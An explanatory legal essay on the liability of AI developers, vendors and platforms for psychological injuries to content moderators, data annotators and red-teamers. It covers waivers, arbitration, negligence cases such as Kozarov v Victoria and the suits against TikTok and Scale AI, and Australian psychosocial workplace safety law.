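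A freelance red-teamer can rely on this rule just as an employee can, without having to satisfy anything like the *Tunkl* test. The Act still applies if the company chose foreign law for the contract mainly to avoid it. The worker must still prove that the company was negligent. Aoife works in Dublin, so her claim would depend on Irish law instead.

Section 2 of the Act also provides that a person's agreement to a waiver, or awareness of it, does not in itself show that they voluntarily accepted the risk. A company whose waiver has failed therefore cannot rely on the signature alone as evidence that the worker accepted the danger.

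### Assumption of risk

A company can argue that a worker knew about a danger and freely chose to face it, a defence called assumption of risk. It can rely on an express agreement, or ask the court to infer acceptance from the worker's behaviour. A signed warning is evidence that the worker knew about the danger, but much weaker evidence that the worker had a free choice.

In *Smith v Baker* (1891), Britain's highest court held that a labourer had not accepted the risk of his employer's negligence merely by staying in a job he knew was dangerous. He was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head, and one fell on him. An annotator who stays on a project because she has rent to pay is in much the same position.

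California has largely removed the assumption-of-risk defence in claims by employees against their employers. Under section 2801 of the Labor Code, an employer sued for negligence cannot argue that the employee "expressly or impliedly assumed the risk", and no contract can restore that argument. The California Supreme Court has explained that this part of the code applies where workers' compensation does not. Under section 3708, an employer that failed to buy required compensation insurance also loses the defence, and is presumed negligent unless it proves otherwise.

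That presumption could be expensive for a platform that treats its annotators as contractors, because it is unlikely to have insured them. If a court decided that they had been employees, the platform would probably have to prove that it had been careful, whatever warnings they had signed. These sections concern the employer's liability, so they do not help a genuine freelancer or a vendor's employee who sues the developer instead of the vendor. In those cases a signed warning can still help the defence.

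A signed warning can be just as useful to the worker. To win a negligence claim, the worker must show that the company could have foreseen the injury, and a form that mentions PTSD is strong evidence of that. Cori Crider, then director of Foxglove, made this point when the Accenture form became public: "Now we see it in black and white." Once the worker has proved that the company knew of the danger, the company has to show that it took reasonable steps to reduce it. A warning is one such step, but a court may well ask about quotas, breaks and treatment too. Hugh Baran of the National Employment Law Project, who reviewed the form for The Verge, said that signatures do not remove an employer's statutory safety duties.

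Saying nothing about the risk would be a mistake, though a cautious lawyer might recommend it. After years of lawsuits and press reports, a developer would struggle to convince a court that it had never heard of the risk, and workers could also complain that nobody had warned them.

The date of a warning matters too. Some of the moderators in Austin had been doing the job for more than a year when they received the form, so their signatures could not show that they had accepted the risk before they faced it. One told The Verge that they would never have taken the job had they known how it would affect their mental health. In a lawsuit, that statement would be evidence of causation, because it links the missing warning to the injury.

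### Why an arbitration clause can succeed where a waiver fails

In 2021 Ashley Velez took a job in Nevada with Telus International, a vendor that supplied moderators to TikTok. As a condition of employment she signed Telus's standard contract, which sent virtually all claims between her and "the Company" to arbitration and gave the arbitrator "exclusive authority" to decide whether the agreement was enforceable. TikTok was not a party to the contract. In 2022 Velez sued TikTok but not Telus. She alleged that TikTok's quotas and accuracy tests had put her mental health at risk by keeping her from getting adequate breaks or support.

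In *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted TikTok's request to send Velez's claim to arbitration under Telus's contract. Judge Chhabria rejected TikTok's argument that an arbitrator should decide whether TikTok could use the arbitration clause at all, pointing out that the same reasoning would let a stranger who attacked Velez after work send her lawsuit to an arbitrator. But he found that Nevada law lets an outsider use an arbitration agreement when the claimant alleges "substantially interdependent and concerted misconduct" by the outsider and a company that signed it. Velez had alleged that TikTok set the rules, and only Telus could have enforced them by docking pay or denying promotions.

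To hold a developer responsible, a vendor's employee will usually want to show that the developer controlled her work, but under this reasoning, stronger evidence of control makes it easier for the developer to invoke the vendor's arbitration clause. The order covered only Velez, and the claims of her fellow plaintiff, Reece Young, stayed in court.

A waiver fails under section 1668 because it exempts the company from responsibility. An arbitration clause only moves the claim from court to an arbitrator, who can award damages. The Federal Arbitration Act also generally requires American courts to enforce these clauses as they would other contracts.

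The obstacle is mostly practical. A psychological injury claim needs medical experts and many hours of legal work, and a class-action ban prevents workers from sharing that cost. Workers also can't always rely on one another's victories. Anderson, Bjork and Maatman describe a dispute between travelling healthcare workers and their agency, Aya, in *California Court Of Appeal Severs Overbroad And One-Sided Terms*, a digest from a law firm that advises employers. Four workers challenged the same kind of arbitration agreement before four arbitrators, two of whom found it invalid and two of whom upheld it. A trial judge then used the two wins to free 255 other workers from their agreements, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision, so each worker's agreement needed its own ruling.

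### When is an arbitration clause too unfair to enforce?

A worker can ask the court not to enforce the agreement on the ground that it is unconscionable. In California, the worker must show some procedural unconscionability, which concerns how the company obtained the signature (for example, by pressure or surprise), and some substantive unconscionability, which concerns how one-sided the terms are. Courts use a sliding scale, so a very unfair signing process can make up for less unfair terms.

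The California Supreme Court refined the state's unconscionability test in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan* in February 2026. The employer had given Evangelina Fuentes less than five minutes to review a long agreement in small, blurry print, according to Axelrad's (2026) *California Supreme Court – Contract formatting issues do not result in substantive unconscionability*. The court held that unreadable print counts only towards the procedural part of the test, because small print does not make a fair term unfair. But where the signing process was very unfair, judges must "closely scrutinize" the terms, as Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *The California Supreme Court Refines Unconscionability Analysis in Employment Arbitration Agreements* explains. They must also read ambiguities against the party that drafted the agreement, and they may not start from a presumption in favour of arbitration, according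 to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce summary (2026).

Under *Fuentes*, a confidentiality agreement may also affect whether an arbitration agreement can be enforced. Fuentes later signed two confidentiality agreements that appeared to let only the employer take certain claims to court. According to Sheppard Mullin's *California Supreme Court Warns That Confidentiality Agreements May Undermine Arbitration Agreements*, a confidentiality agreement that is silent or unclear about where disputes go may imply permission to litigate, which could make the whole arrangement one-sided. A red-teamer who has signed both an arbitration agreement and a confidentiality agreement should therefore show both to a lawyer, because the confidentiality agreement might help her avoid arbitration.

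A worker who proves that some terms are unfair may still be bound by the rest of the agreement. In *Salazar v. CN Motor*, which became a binding precedent in November 2026, a California appeal court found several terms highly one-sided. One required the employee to arbitrate disputes "of any nature", even with companies only loosely connected to the employer. The court removed the offending terms but still sent Luis Salazar's individual claims to arbitration, leaving the trial court to rule on the class-action ban. He preferred Spanish and had signed in English, but the court gave this little weight because he had not told the employer about any difficulty or asked for a translation. Many annotators join platforms online and in a second language, so this reasoning could affect them.

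A worker can enter into an arbitration agreement just by clicking a box. Anderson and colleagues report that in October 2026 a federal court in Washington State held a worker to an arbitration clause that he had accepted in a pop-up box and could not remember. Federal law exempts disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment from arbitration agreements signed in advance, and California's arbitration law will do the same from January 2027. These exemptions would help an annotator whose supervisor harassed her, but it is much less clear that they would help one who fell ill from reading the sexual material in her assigned tasks.

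### How task designers decide what to disclose

An honest warning is still worth giving, because it lets people avoid work that might harm them. But on crowdsourcing platforms, a task designer with no training in such decisions often decides whether to give one. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers for 60 to 90 minutes each. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and nine had designed tasks that asked people to provoke harmful output from a model. The interviewers asked each designer to describe a real task, including what they had told workers and what happened afterwards.

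The designers first had to guess how much workers could bear, without shared standards or direct advice from the workers. One assumed that regular internet users were already hardened to such material. Another reviewed the content with colleagues to agree on a limit.

Their warnings were just as varied. Some thought an accurate task description was warning enough. One listed keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups" and left workers to infer what they meant, though that designer also described giving explicit warnings about hate speech. Another mentioned possible "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. A few named the likely effects, such as fear and depression.

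Several designers told workers they could leave at any time. One explained that leaving early did not count against a worker, but the worker would lose the payment for the task. Under that rule, someone who has read nine out of ten distressing passages has a financial reason to read the last one.

Designers rarely faced consequences for a poor warning. One said their company had guidelines but would not discipline anyone who ignored them. Only one described a department that checked every part of a task before it went out. All the university designers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

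Designers could also miss the harm that followed. One had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers would exaggerate their complaints. On one platform, people who quit a task early never saw the feedback form, though they may have been the ones the task had upset. Another designer learned of the harm only when a worker wrote to say that the content had given him PTSD.

The main argument against detailed warnings was that they might spoil the data. If a designer wants spontaneous reactions to a biased job advertisement, telling people to look for bias could change their answers. Warnings and screening could also put off some workers and slow the project. Other designers thought warnings improved the data, and one noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly.

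Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and good data a "false binary", but the interviews show only what designers believe, and nobody compared the answers of warned and unwarned workers. The concern about bias is reasonable in some studies, but it is a poor reason to conceal that a task contains graphic violence. The sample came mainly from universities, research groups and small organisations in the United States, so practice at a large outsourcing firm may be better or worse.

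### What a warning must contain

Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content*, written for employers after contractors sued Scale AI over psychological injuries, advises companies to tell workers what types of data they will handle and to let them opt out of disturbing content. That is a sensible minimum, but a company could follow it by warning only of "sensitive content", which is too vague to help a worker much in deciding whether to opt out.

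A useful warning would have told Aoife that she would read about 200 passages a day, that about a third described the sexual abuse of children in graphic detail, and that she would have to label each one. It would have told her whether she would have to write such material herself, since some red-teamers find that especially disturbing. It would also have said that some people who do similar work develop insomnia, depression or PTSD, and that nobody knows exactly how many. She should have received the warning before she accepted the job, in a language she reads easily, and again whenever the vendor moved her to a different kind of material.

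None of this has to bias her labels, because the vendor can tell her that she will see graphic abuse without telling her which passages the developer expects her to flag. If a study depends on surprise, the designer can recruit people who have already agreed to see that category of material, and explain the purpose afterwards.

The warning should also state what happens if a worker refuses. If she would lose her job or her pay for work already done, her signature is as much evidence that she needed the money as that she accepted the risk. A vendor that wants real consent has to offer her other work at the same rate if she refuses, or at least pay her for the time she has spent. It should also tell her whom to contact if she becomes ill, and that she keeps her right to claim compensation if she signs.

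## What have injury lawsuits won?

Content moderators in the United States have won settlements worth more than $50 million, nearly all of it from Facebook. No court is publicly known to have ruled that a technology company negligently injured the people who review or write harmful content for it. The most useful judgment on this kind of injury is from Australia and concerns a lawyer in a prosecutors' office who fell ill after working on sexual-offence cases.

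### When the work itself is the warning

Zagi Kozarov was a newly admitted solicitor when she joined the sexual-offences unit of Victoria's Office of Public Prosecutions in June 2009. She met abused children and their families, prepared children for cross-examination, and sometimes had to watch child pornography. She was diagnosed with PTSD in February 2012 and later with major depression. She sued her employer, the State of Victoria, and in *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022) all seven judges of the High Court of Australia found in her favour.

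Her lawyers had based the case on an earlier decision, *Koehler v Cerebos*. Under *Koehler*, an employer may assume that employees can cope with the job they agreed to do unless there are "evident signs" that they might suffer a psychiatric injury. Kozarov therefore tried to prove that she had shown such signs by the end of August 2011.

Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Keane thought Kozarov had made her case harder than necessary. They wrote that some work is "inherently and obviously dangerous" to an employee's psychiatric health, and that an employer who offers it must take precautions without waiting for symptoms. The office had known about the danger since at least January 2008, when its Vicarious Trauma Policy described such trauma as an unavoidable consequence of working with survivors. The two judges thought the state had been in breach of its duty since Kozarov's first day.

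Justice Edelman held that the nature and extent of the work made psychiatric injury foreseeable for everyone in the unit, even without the written policy. An employer therefore could not have avoided liability by never writing one.

The office largely ignored its own policy. Managers were supposed to encourage staff to rotate out of traumatic work, but none did, and a solicitor who wanted to move had to apply for an advertised job. Managers also had no training in recognising when someone was struggling.

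Kozarov gave her managers many signs that she was struggling. She told colleagues that she would not let her son be an altar boy and that she dreamed of her own children as the complainants in her cases. She had at least 25 files, above the desirable maximum of 20. In June 2011 she resisted taking on a case about two children abused by their grandfather because she could not manage it with her other work, but her managers gave it to her anyway. She became dizzy during the trial and went on sick leave. While she was away, one of the children attempted suicide. The deputy manager knew about the attempt but did not discuss it with her. On Kozarov's first day back, her manager suggested that she was not coping, and she replied with long, distressed emails. Even then, nobody checked on her welfare or offered her a clinical assessment.

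The judges disagreed about how much these signs proved. Kiefel and Keane gave little weight to a memorandum in which Kozarov and her colleagues complained of stress from overwork, reasoning that ordinary bargaining would become risky for employers if they had to treat every such complaint as a sign of illness. The other judges accepted that the signs, taken together, had put the state on notice.

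The disagreement matters to annotators because they often complain about quotas. A vendor might not realize from a group complaint about pace that anyone is ill, whereas a complaint like Aoife's, about her own sleep, gives much clearer notice.

If a court elsewhere followed Kiefel and Keane, some annotators would not need to have complained, because a vendor that takes on a project labelling accounts of child abuse knows from the start what the work involves. The contractors who judged Copilot's image edits would have a harder case, at least at first, because the disturbing requests they saw were mixed in with ordinary ones. *Kozarov* does not bind courts outside Australia, but judges in Ireland, Kenya or Britain can adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive.

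### Would she have agreed to move?

Kozarov's PTSD began in April 2011, four months before the date on which her lawyers based her case. She could therefore recover damages only for harm after that date, when her PTSD grew worse and she developed depression. To do so, she had to prove that if the office had acted properly, she would have accepted an assessment, the clinician would have found PTSD, and she would have agreed to move to work that did not involve sexual offences.

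The trial judge believed all of this and awarded her damages, which Lawyers Weekly put at $435,000. Victoria's Court of Appeal overturned the award because it was not persuaded that she would have moved. She had never testified that she would have, and she had applied for a promotion within the unit the day before the argument with her manager. She had also told him she was "passionate" about continuing.

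The High Court restored the award. Kozarov had applied for the promotion without knowing that she had PTSD, so the application was poor evidence of what she would have done with a diagnosis and proper advice. A psychiatrist had testified that a large majority of people accept such advice, and Kozarov had asked to leave the unit in February 2012.

Edelman went further, though he did not need to decide the point. He wrote that by the end of August 2011 the danger may have been so great that the office should have moved her whether she agreed or not. He reasoned that an employer would breach its duty by letting someone with a serious physical vulnerability stay in a job likely to injure them, and he saw no reason to treat psychiatric injury differently. If he is right, a vendor can't always rely on a right to opt out, and may have to take an annotator off a project once it knows she is becoming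 ill.

The trial judge found that neither a better safety system nor better training would necessarily have prevented Kozarov's illness on its own. Edelman noted that the two together might have, but Kozarov's lawyers had not argued this. A claimant who lists several missing safeguards should therefore explain what they would have achieved together, or the defence can dismiss them one at a time.

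### Why American employees usually cannot sue

An American employee in Kozarov's position usually could not have brought her claim. In return for workers' compensation, which covers treatment and part of lost wages, an employee generally gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence. Workers' compensation does not normally pay for pain and suffering, which can be a large part of a court award for psychiatric illness.

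Claiming for a mental injury can also be hard. In California, work must usually be the predominant cause of a psychiatric injury, and the employee must have worked for that employer for at least six months unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused the injury. An annotator who breaks down in the third month of a project, after reading hundreds of abusive passages of the kind routine in that job, may receive no compensation.

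The workers' compensation bar protects the contractor that employs a worker but does not automatically protect the company that hired the contractor, as Judge Vince Chhabria explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023). American moderators have therefore mostly sued the platforms instead of the outsourcing firms that employed them.

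It also means that two people in Los Angeles who do the same red-teaming, one as an employee and the other as a freelancer, have different remedies. The employee gets insurance but cannot sue her employer for negligence, while the freelancer has no insurance but can sue for full damages. Most people are better off as employees, because a modest payment without proof of fault is worth more than the right to bring a case they can't afford. Someone with a severe illness and strong evidence of carelessness could be far better off as a freelancer.

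In California, a company that has called its workers contractors would rarely defeat an injury lawsuit by saying they were employees and claiming an employer's protection from such suits, because employees can sue an employer that never insured them.

### Microsoft, Facebook and YouTube

Henry Soto and Greg Blauert were direct employees of Microsoft, so the compensation bar was an obstacle to their suit. In December 2016 they sued in Washington State, alleging that they had developed PTSD from reviewing child-abuse images and other violent material for the company's online safety team, and that Microsoft had not warned or supported them properly. Microsoft disputed the claims and pointed to its counselling and to tools that made the images less realistic. *Soto v. Microsoft* has no known published ruling on negligence.

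Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook posts in California, sued Facebook in 2018 after developing PTSD, although her employer was a staffing firm, Pro Unlimited. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million, according to Tubefilter's *Two TikTok moderators are suing ByteDance* (2022), and admitted no wrongdoing.

The settlement covered about 11,250 moderators in four states and averaged roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone was to receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more, up to $50,000 in the most serious cases. The Australian court awarded one lawyer, Kozarov, A$435,000. The amounts differ partly because moderators could collect the minimum payment without showing that they were ill, while Kozarov spent a decade establishing that she was ill and what had caused it.

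Facebook also promised changes to the work that, unlike the money, could help future moderators. Moderators would be able to watch videos in black and white with the sound off by default, and Facebook's American vendors would provide weekly individual sessions with a mental health professional and monthly group sessions. The vendors also had to screen applicants for emotional resilience.

A former YouTube moderator, suing as Jane Doe, brought similar claims in September 2020. She too had worked through a staffing firm. YouTube settled in 2022 for about $4.3 million.

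Not every suit ended in payment. Goldman (2023), in *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators’ Lawsuit*, lists *Garrett-Alfred v. Facebook* and *Aguilo v. Cognizant* as failures, and could not tell why the TikTok moderators had got further than those plaintiffs.

### TikTok's software and quotas

Ashley Velez moderated TikTok videos from May to November 2021. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2022), she said she cried for two hours over a video of a child being beaten. She and Reece Young sued TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, in March 2022. They worked for outside firms, Telus and Atrium, but alleged that those firms did little more than pay them.

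Shaak writes in *Class Action* that, according to the complaint, moderators typically spent no more than 25 seconds on a video and watched several at once to meet their quotas. They also had to sign confidentiality agreements, which they said made the harm worse by preventing them from talking about what they had seen.

ByteDance replied that it could not be liable for injuries covered by workers' compensation. According to Courthouse News, it also argued that the moderators had not shown that ByteDance stopped their employers from adopting the safeguards the moderators wanted. California law gave this argument some support. A company that hires a contractor is not ordinarily liable for injuries to the contractor's employees, because it has delegated responsibility for safety to a firm that should know the work better.

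An exception applies when the company keeps enough control over part of the work that the contractor has no real freedom to do that part its own way, and the company uses that control in a way that contributes to the injury. Inspecting the work or suggesting changes is not enough alone.

Chhabria found that the moderators had plausibly alleged all of this, mainly because they had to use TikTok's software and apparently only TikTok could alter it. TikTok could have blurred the images, muted the sound or removed the colour. It could also have sorted violent videos from harmless ones more accurately, to give people breaks from the violent ones. Telus and Atrium could provide counselling, but they could not change what appeared on the screen. The judge did not think a company should escape liability for blocking an obvious precaution just because the contractor could treat some of the damage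 afterwards.

TikTok had also allegedly promised that moderators could opt out of viewing child pornography, but its faulty sorting kept putting graphic videos into queues meant to exclude them. Under California law, a company that promises a safety measure and carelessly fails to provide it can be liable for injuries that result. The faulty software could also count as unsafe equipment, as a defective ladder would.

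Responsibility for the quotas was less clear. TikTok enforced them through its own software, and they allegedly left moderators too little time to use the limited therapy their employers offered. But Telus and Atrium arguably should have judged whether the pace was safe and objected if it was not.

Last, TikTok argued that these exceptions covered only physical injuries. Chhabria rejected this argument. California limits negligence claims for purely emotional harm, but the question is whether the company owed the worker a duty in the circumstances. TikTok had not explained why it owed none when the work made psychological injury so foreseeable. This is probably the most valuable part of the ruling for annotators and red-teamers, who will rarely have a physical injury.

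Goldman, who writes a blog on technology law, worried that services could not meet such a standard. Platforms use human moderators partly because software sorts content badly, so some violent videos will always end up in the wrong queue. He also doubted that judges should decide what quota is reasonable. His point about sorting is a good one, but negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect sorting, and TikTok could have muted videos without sorting them. A court also can't avoid the question of pace if the pace of work made people ill.

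The ruling has more serious limits. Chhabria had to assume the allegations were true, and no trial tested them. He applied California law to people who had worked in Tennessee and Nevada, only because neither side asked for another state's law. As a trial judge, he could not bind other courts.

The judge then sent Velez's claims to arbitration. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Deny Class Certification* (2024), he wrote that people who had signed arbitration agreements would almost certainly have to be left out of the proposed class, cutting it from about 12,600 moderators to between 4,100 and 4,300.

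In February 2025 the judge refused to certify even the smaller class. He had suggested at the hearing that the case might raise too many individual issues (Eslinger, *TikTok Moderators Alleging Harm Face Uphill Cert. Battle*, 2025). Young also lacked standing to seek some of the changes he wanted, because he no longer did the job. *Class Certification Denied In Moderator Suit Against TikTok For Lack Of Standing* (Mealey's, 2025) explains that a court can sometimes overlook this if nobody stays in a job long enough to bring a case, but Young had not provided evidence of that. The same problem could arise on short annotation projects, so a worker who hopes to change how a project is run should collect evidence of how quickly people leave.

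Young settled with TikTok on 8 August 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). Because no class had been certified, the settlement gave the other moderators no right to payment.

### Ireland and Spain

In Ireland, as in Australia, an employee can sue her own employer for negligence. Chris Gray moderated Facebook posts in Dublin through CPL, the group Covalen belongs to. He sued CPL and Facebook in the High Court in December 2019, and other moderators later sued too. No judgment on whether the companies were negligent is publicly known, so Aoife would have no Irish decision on moderation to rely on.

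A moderator in Barcelona who had reviewed Facebook and Instagram content for a Telus subsidiary won a narrower claim. In January 2024 a labour court there held that the mental illness that had put him on sick leave was a work accident rather than an ordinary illness, a classification that brings better sickness benefits.

He had to show only that the work had made him ill, not that anyone had been careless. That finding is still substantial, because many claims for psychiatric injury fail on causation. To win damages from his employer as well, he would have to prove that it had breached a duty to protect him.

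### *Schuster v. Scale AI*

The lawsuit that bears most directly on AI work began on 17 January 2025, when contract workers for Outlier filed a proposed class action in federal court in California against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They said they had worked on projects for clients including Alphabet and Meta, but they did not sue the clients.

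The workers allege that they had to write and monitor material about suicide, sexual predation, child sexual assault and other violence. Some describe hours-long conversations in which a model kept generating follow-up questions about a disturbing scenario and they had to concentrate on every answer. According to Epstein Becker Green, the injuries they claim include PTSD, depression and anxiety. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the further harm people suffer when an organisation they depend on fails to protect them. Neither is a separate ground for suing, and a court will find it easier to award damages for a diagnosed illness.

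The plaintiffs allege that the companies were negligent because they did not accurately disclose what the work involved and did not provide adequate safeguards. They also say the companies ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained. Proof of retaliation would badly damage any defence based on the plaintiffs' freedom to leave a project.

They also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can use it to order a company to change its practices or return money, but not to compensate someone for an illness. Chhabria dismissed the same claim in the TikTok case because the moderators had worked outside California. Outlier's contractors work from home, so claims by those in other states could be dismissed for the same reason.

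Scale AI disputed the claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Scale may point to the warnings and penalty-free opt-outs that it promises contributors. If the workers received specific warnings and could switch to other paid work, they will struggle to prove a breach. But if a contributor can show that she got no warning, or lost work after opting out, Scale will find it hard to argue that such precautions were unnecessary or impractical, since it says it already takes them.

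The workers have one advantage over Velez and Young. They dealt with Scale's own platform, so Scale cannot easily say that it delegated their safety to another employer. Classifying them as contractors may also leave the negligence claim open, for the reasons above. Scale settled a separate misclassification suit, *McKinney v. Scale AI*, without admitting liability, so that case did not decide whether the workers were employees.

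The biggest difficulty for the workers suing Scale may be keeping their case a class action. One person may have spent weeks acting out suicidal conversations while another saw a few violent prompts in an afternoon, and their medical histories will differ. The workers could try to limit the class to people on the same project who received the same warning. The court could then decide a question common to all of them, such as whether the warning was adequate, and consider each person's illness later. No publicly known ruling has decided whether Scale was negligent.

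### What a settlement establishes

A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding it, so it sets no precedent. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a settlement to prove that the company was at fault, but a judge may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that the company knew about a risk.

The settlement amount isn't a good measure of the harm either. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and expose embarrassing documents. Workers may accept a low offer because they need treatment now. Facebook chose to pay $52 million, about $4,600 per moderator, rather than continue the case, but we can't tell from that amount how many of the 11,250 moderators were ill or how many the work had made ill.

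Promises to change the work may be worth more than the money, but they protect only the workers the agreement covers. Facebook's agreement covered its American vendors, so it did not protect the moderators at Sama in Nairobi, whose work continued until 2023.

Settlements also keep evidence out of public view. Because Kozarov's case went to judgment, anyone can read what her managers knew, which parts of their policy they ignored, and what would probably have prevented the worst of her illness. Young had good reason to take TikTok's offer once he had lost the class, but the next moderator will still have to prove that the sorting was faulty and the quotas too high.

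## What does workplace safety law require for psychological hazards?

Australian law requires companies to reduce psychological hazards at work before anyone falls ill, and in most of the country it protects freelancers as well as employees. The European Union and the United Kingdom impose a more general duty that also covers mental health. Federal safety law in the United States does very little about psychological harm.

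A safety regulator has to show that a company exposed people to a risk and did not take a precaution it reasonably could have. It does not have to prove that the work made a particular person ill, a point on which many lawsuits fail. But any fine goes to the state rather than to the worker.

### Prevention and compensation

On 1 July 2026, New South Wales strengthened its rules on preventing psychological harm at work but made it harder to claim compensation for a psychological injury. Employers must now follow the state's code of practice on psychosocial hazards or show that their own approach is at least as safe, according to *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses* (Cueto, 2026). Inspectors can act on a breach of the code without waiting for an injury. Workers claiming compensation must now describe specific incidents, with dates and the people involved, and can no longer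 rely on general allegations of stress.

The government's reason was cost. The average psychological claim in the state rose from A$146,000 in 2019–20 to A$288,542 in 2024–25. Across Australia, mental health claims rose by 169% in a decade and made up 12% of 147,200 serious claims, as Bolivar (2026) reports in *Uninsurable WHS fines meet tougher psychosocial enforcement*.

An annotator in Sydney may therefore be less likely to fall ill than before, but worse off if she does. Someone who breaks down after reading thousands of passages over several months may have no single incident to point to, so she would be wise to keep a dated record of her projects, quotas and any complaints she makes.

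In March 2024, Victoria tightened its rules on compensation for mental injury, largely excluding stress and burnout caused by ordinary work events. Its newer safety regulations do not affect who can claim compensation or an injured worker's right to sue for damages, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions*.

### What Australian companies must do

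Most Australian states and territories base their safety laws on a national model. An agency called Safe Work Australia drafts the model, but federal, state and territory regulators enforce the laws. The main duty falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", which includes companies, public bodies and sole traders.

The definition of "worker" is just as wide, covering anyone who carries out work for the business in any capacity, including contractors, subcontractors and their employees, agency workers and volunteers. A freelance red-teamer in Sydney does not have to prove they were misclassified as a contractor to be protected. A volunteer at a public red-teaming event may also qualify.

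Victoria has its own law, written mainly for employees. Employers there also owe duties to independent contractors and the contractors' employees, but only for matters the employer controls. A platform that sets the timer, quota and task order would find it hard to deny that it controls them.

The Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety (Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work) Code of Practice* (2024) applies mainly to federal agencies, but it shows in detail what is expected under the model law. Its list of hazards includes traumatic material, high job demands, low control over the work, job insecurity and intrusive surveillance. Its examples of traumatic exposure include reading descriptions of other people's painful experiences, and finding evidence of crimes, as online moderators do.

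The legal definition of a psychosocial hazard covers anything about the design or management of work that may cause psychological harm, whether or not the events described were real. If a model invented the story that distressed a worker, that could complicate a diagnosis of PTSD, but it matters much less in safety law.

A company has to identify the hazards, assess the risk where it is not already well understood, control it, and check that the controls work. It must consult workers throughout, which means sharing information with them, giving them a real chance to influence the decision and telling them the outcome. The assessment covers how long, how often and how severely each hazard affects people, and how hazards combine. For example, violent images are more likely to harm someone who also has a punishing quota and nobody to talk to.

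The company must eliminate the risk if that is "reasonably practicable", and otherwise reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the company knows or ought to know, and what precautions are available. Cost comes last, and a company may reject a precaution because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Even then, the company must look for a cheaper precaution.

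A start-up owes its testers the same protection as a large developer doing the same work, because the test does not depend on what a particular company can afford. A company also cannot use the price it agreed for a service as an excuse. A vendor that bid too low on a labelling contract to pay for breaks is still in breach.

One example in the Australian Government's code closely parallels a case in data annotation. Maria, a truck driver, contracts solely to a logistics company whose dispatch manager sets her schedule. She skips rest breaks to meet it and fears losing the contract if she complains again. The code's solution is partly for the logistics company to set more realistic delivery times, add drivers, and discuss scheduling with Maria's own firm. Grace, the annotator in Nairobi, was employed by a vendor, but Meta's system measured her productivity. Australian law would not protect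 her in Kenya, but a developer that ran the same arrangement in Australia could not assume that safety was entirely the vendor's responsibility.

### Victoria's rule against relying on training

Victoria's Psychological Health Regulations took effect on 1 December 2025. WorkSafe Victoria's *New regulations make psychological health a priority* (2025) lists exposure to traumatic events or content among the hazards employers must address.

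Regulation 15, as set out in WorkSafe Victoria's *Control risks*, requires an employer to eliminate the risk if that is reasonably practicable. If it is not, the employer must reduce the risk by changing the work itself, including how managers organise it, the equipment, the systems, the design of the tasks or the surroundings. The employer can add information, instruction or training to these changes, but not as the main measure. It can rely on them alone only when no change to the work is reasonably practicable.

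This is a version of the hierarchy of controls, the rule that removing a hazard comes before reducing it, and reducing it before helping people cope. The traditional hierarchy has six levels, in order of priority: elimination, substitution (replacing the hazard with a milder one), isolation (separating people from it), engineering controls such as machine guards, administrative controls such as rules and training, and protective equipment. Administrative controls rank below engineering controls because they rely on people following them.

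These levels suit physical hazards such as dust and machinery better than psychological ones. The Australian Government's code treats task rotation and breaks as changes to the system of work, which can achieve substitution or isolation. Ireland's safety regulator treats rotation and breaks as administrative controls. WorkSafe Victoria thinks the traditional hierarchy fits psychosocial hazards less well, so the state's version has fewer levels. Reducing how much of the material workers see matters more than how the control is classified.

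### Inspectors, fines and prosecutions

An Australian inspector who finds a breach can issue an improvement notice, which gives the business a deadline to fix it. If the risk is serious and immediate, the inspector can issue a prohibition notice to stop the activity. Regulators use these powers for psychological hazards too. Crosby (2026) reported in *SafeWork puts Moree Plains on notice over psychosocial risk* that a rural council in New South Wales moved quickly in September 2026 to comply with an improvement notice.

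Under the model law, workers can refuse work if they reasonably fear a serious risk from immediate exposure to a hazard. They can also elect a health and safety representative, who, once trained, can issue a provisional improvement notice without waiting for an inspector. These rights are stronger than an opt-out promised on a company's website, because the law also forbids the company to punish people for raising safety concerns. The right to elect a representative is less useful to freelancers who have never met one another and have nobody to elect.

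The prosecution closest to AI work concerned a coroner's court. From at least December 2015 to September 2018, staff at the Coroners Court of Victoria faced traumatic material, heavy workloads and poor working relationships. One worker died by suicide, and many others took stress leave. Court Services Victoria, which runs the state's courts, pleaded guilty to failing to provide a safe workplace. JURIST's *Australia state court fined for ‘deadly work culture’* (2023) reports that it admitted it had not carried out any adequate process to identify risks to its staff's psychological health. In October 2023 a magistrate fined Court Services Victoria A$379,157, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Court body fined almost $380,000 for deadly work culture* (2023).

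Traumatic material was one of several hazards in the case, so it does not establish that exposure alone would have led to a conviction. But the prosecution succeeded under Victoria's general safety duty, two years before the new regulations began, so a regulator could already have prosecuted a labelling firm. The regulations make prosecution easier because failing to control a psychological risk as they require also breaches the general duty, as the law firm Lander & Rogers points out.

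The conviction also came five years after the period it covered, too late to help the people who had worked there, though it may have helped their successors. In its *Response to the Worksafe Sentence*, Court Services Victoria said it had appointed a vicarious trauma project lead and now had technology to help identify staff's exposure to difficult material.

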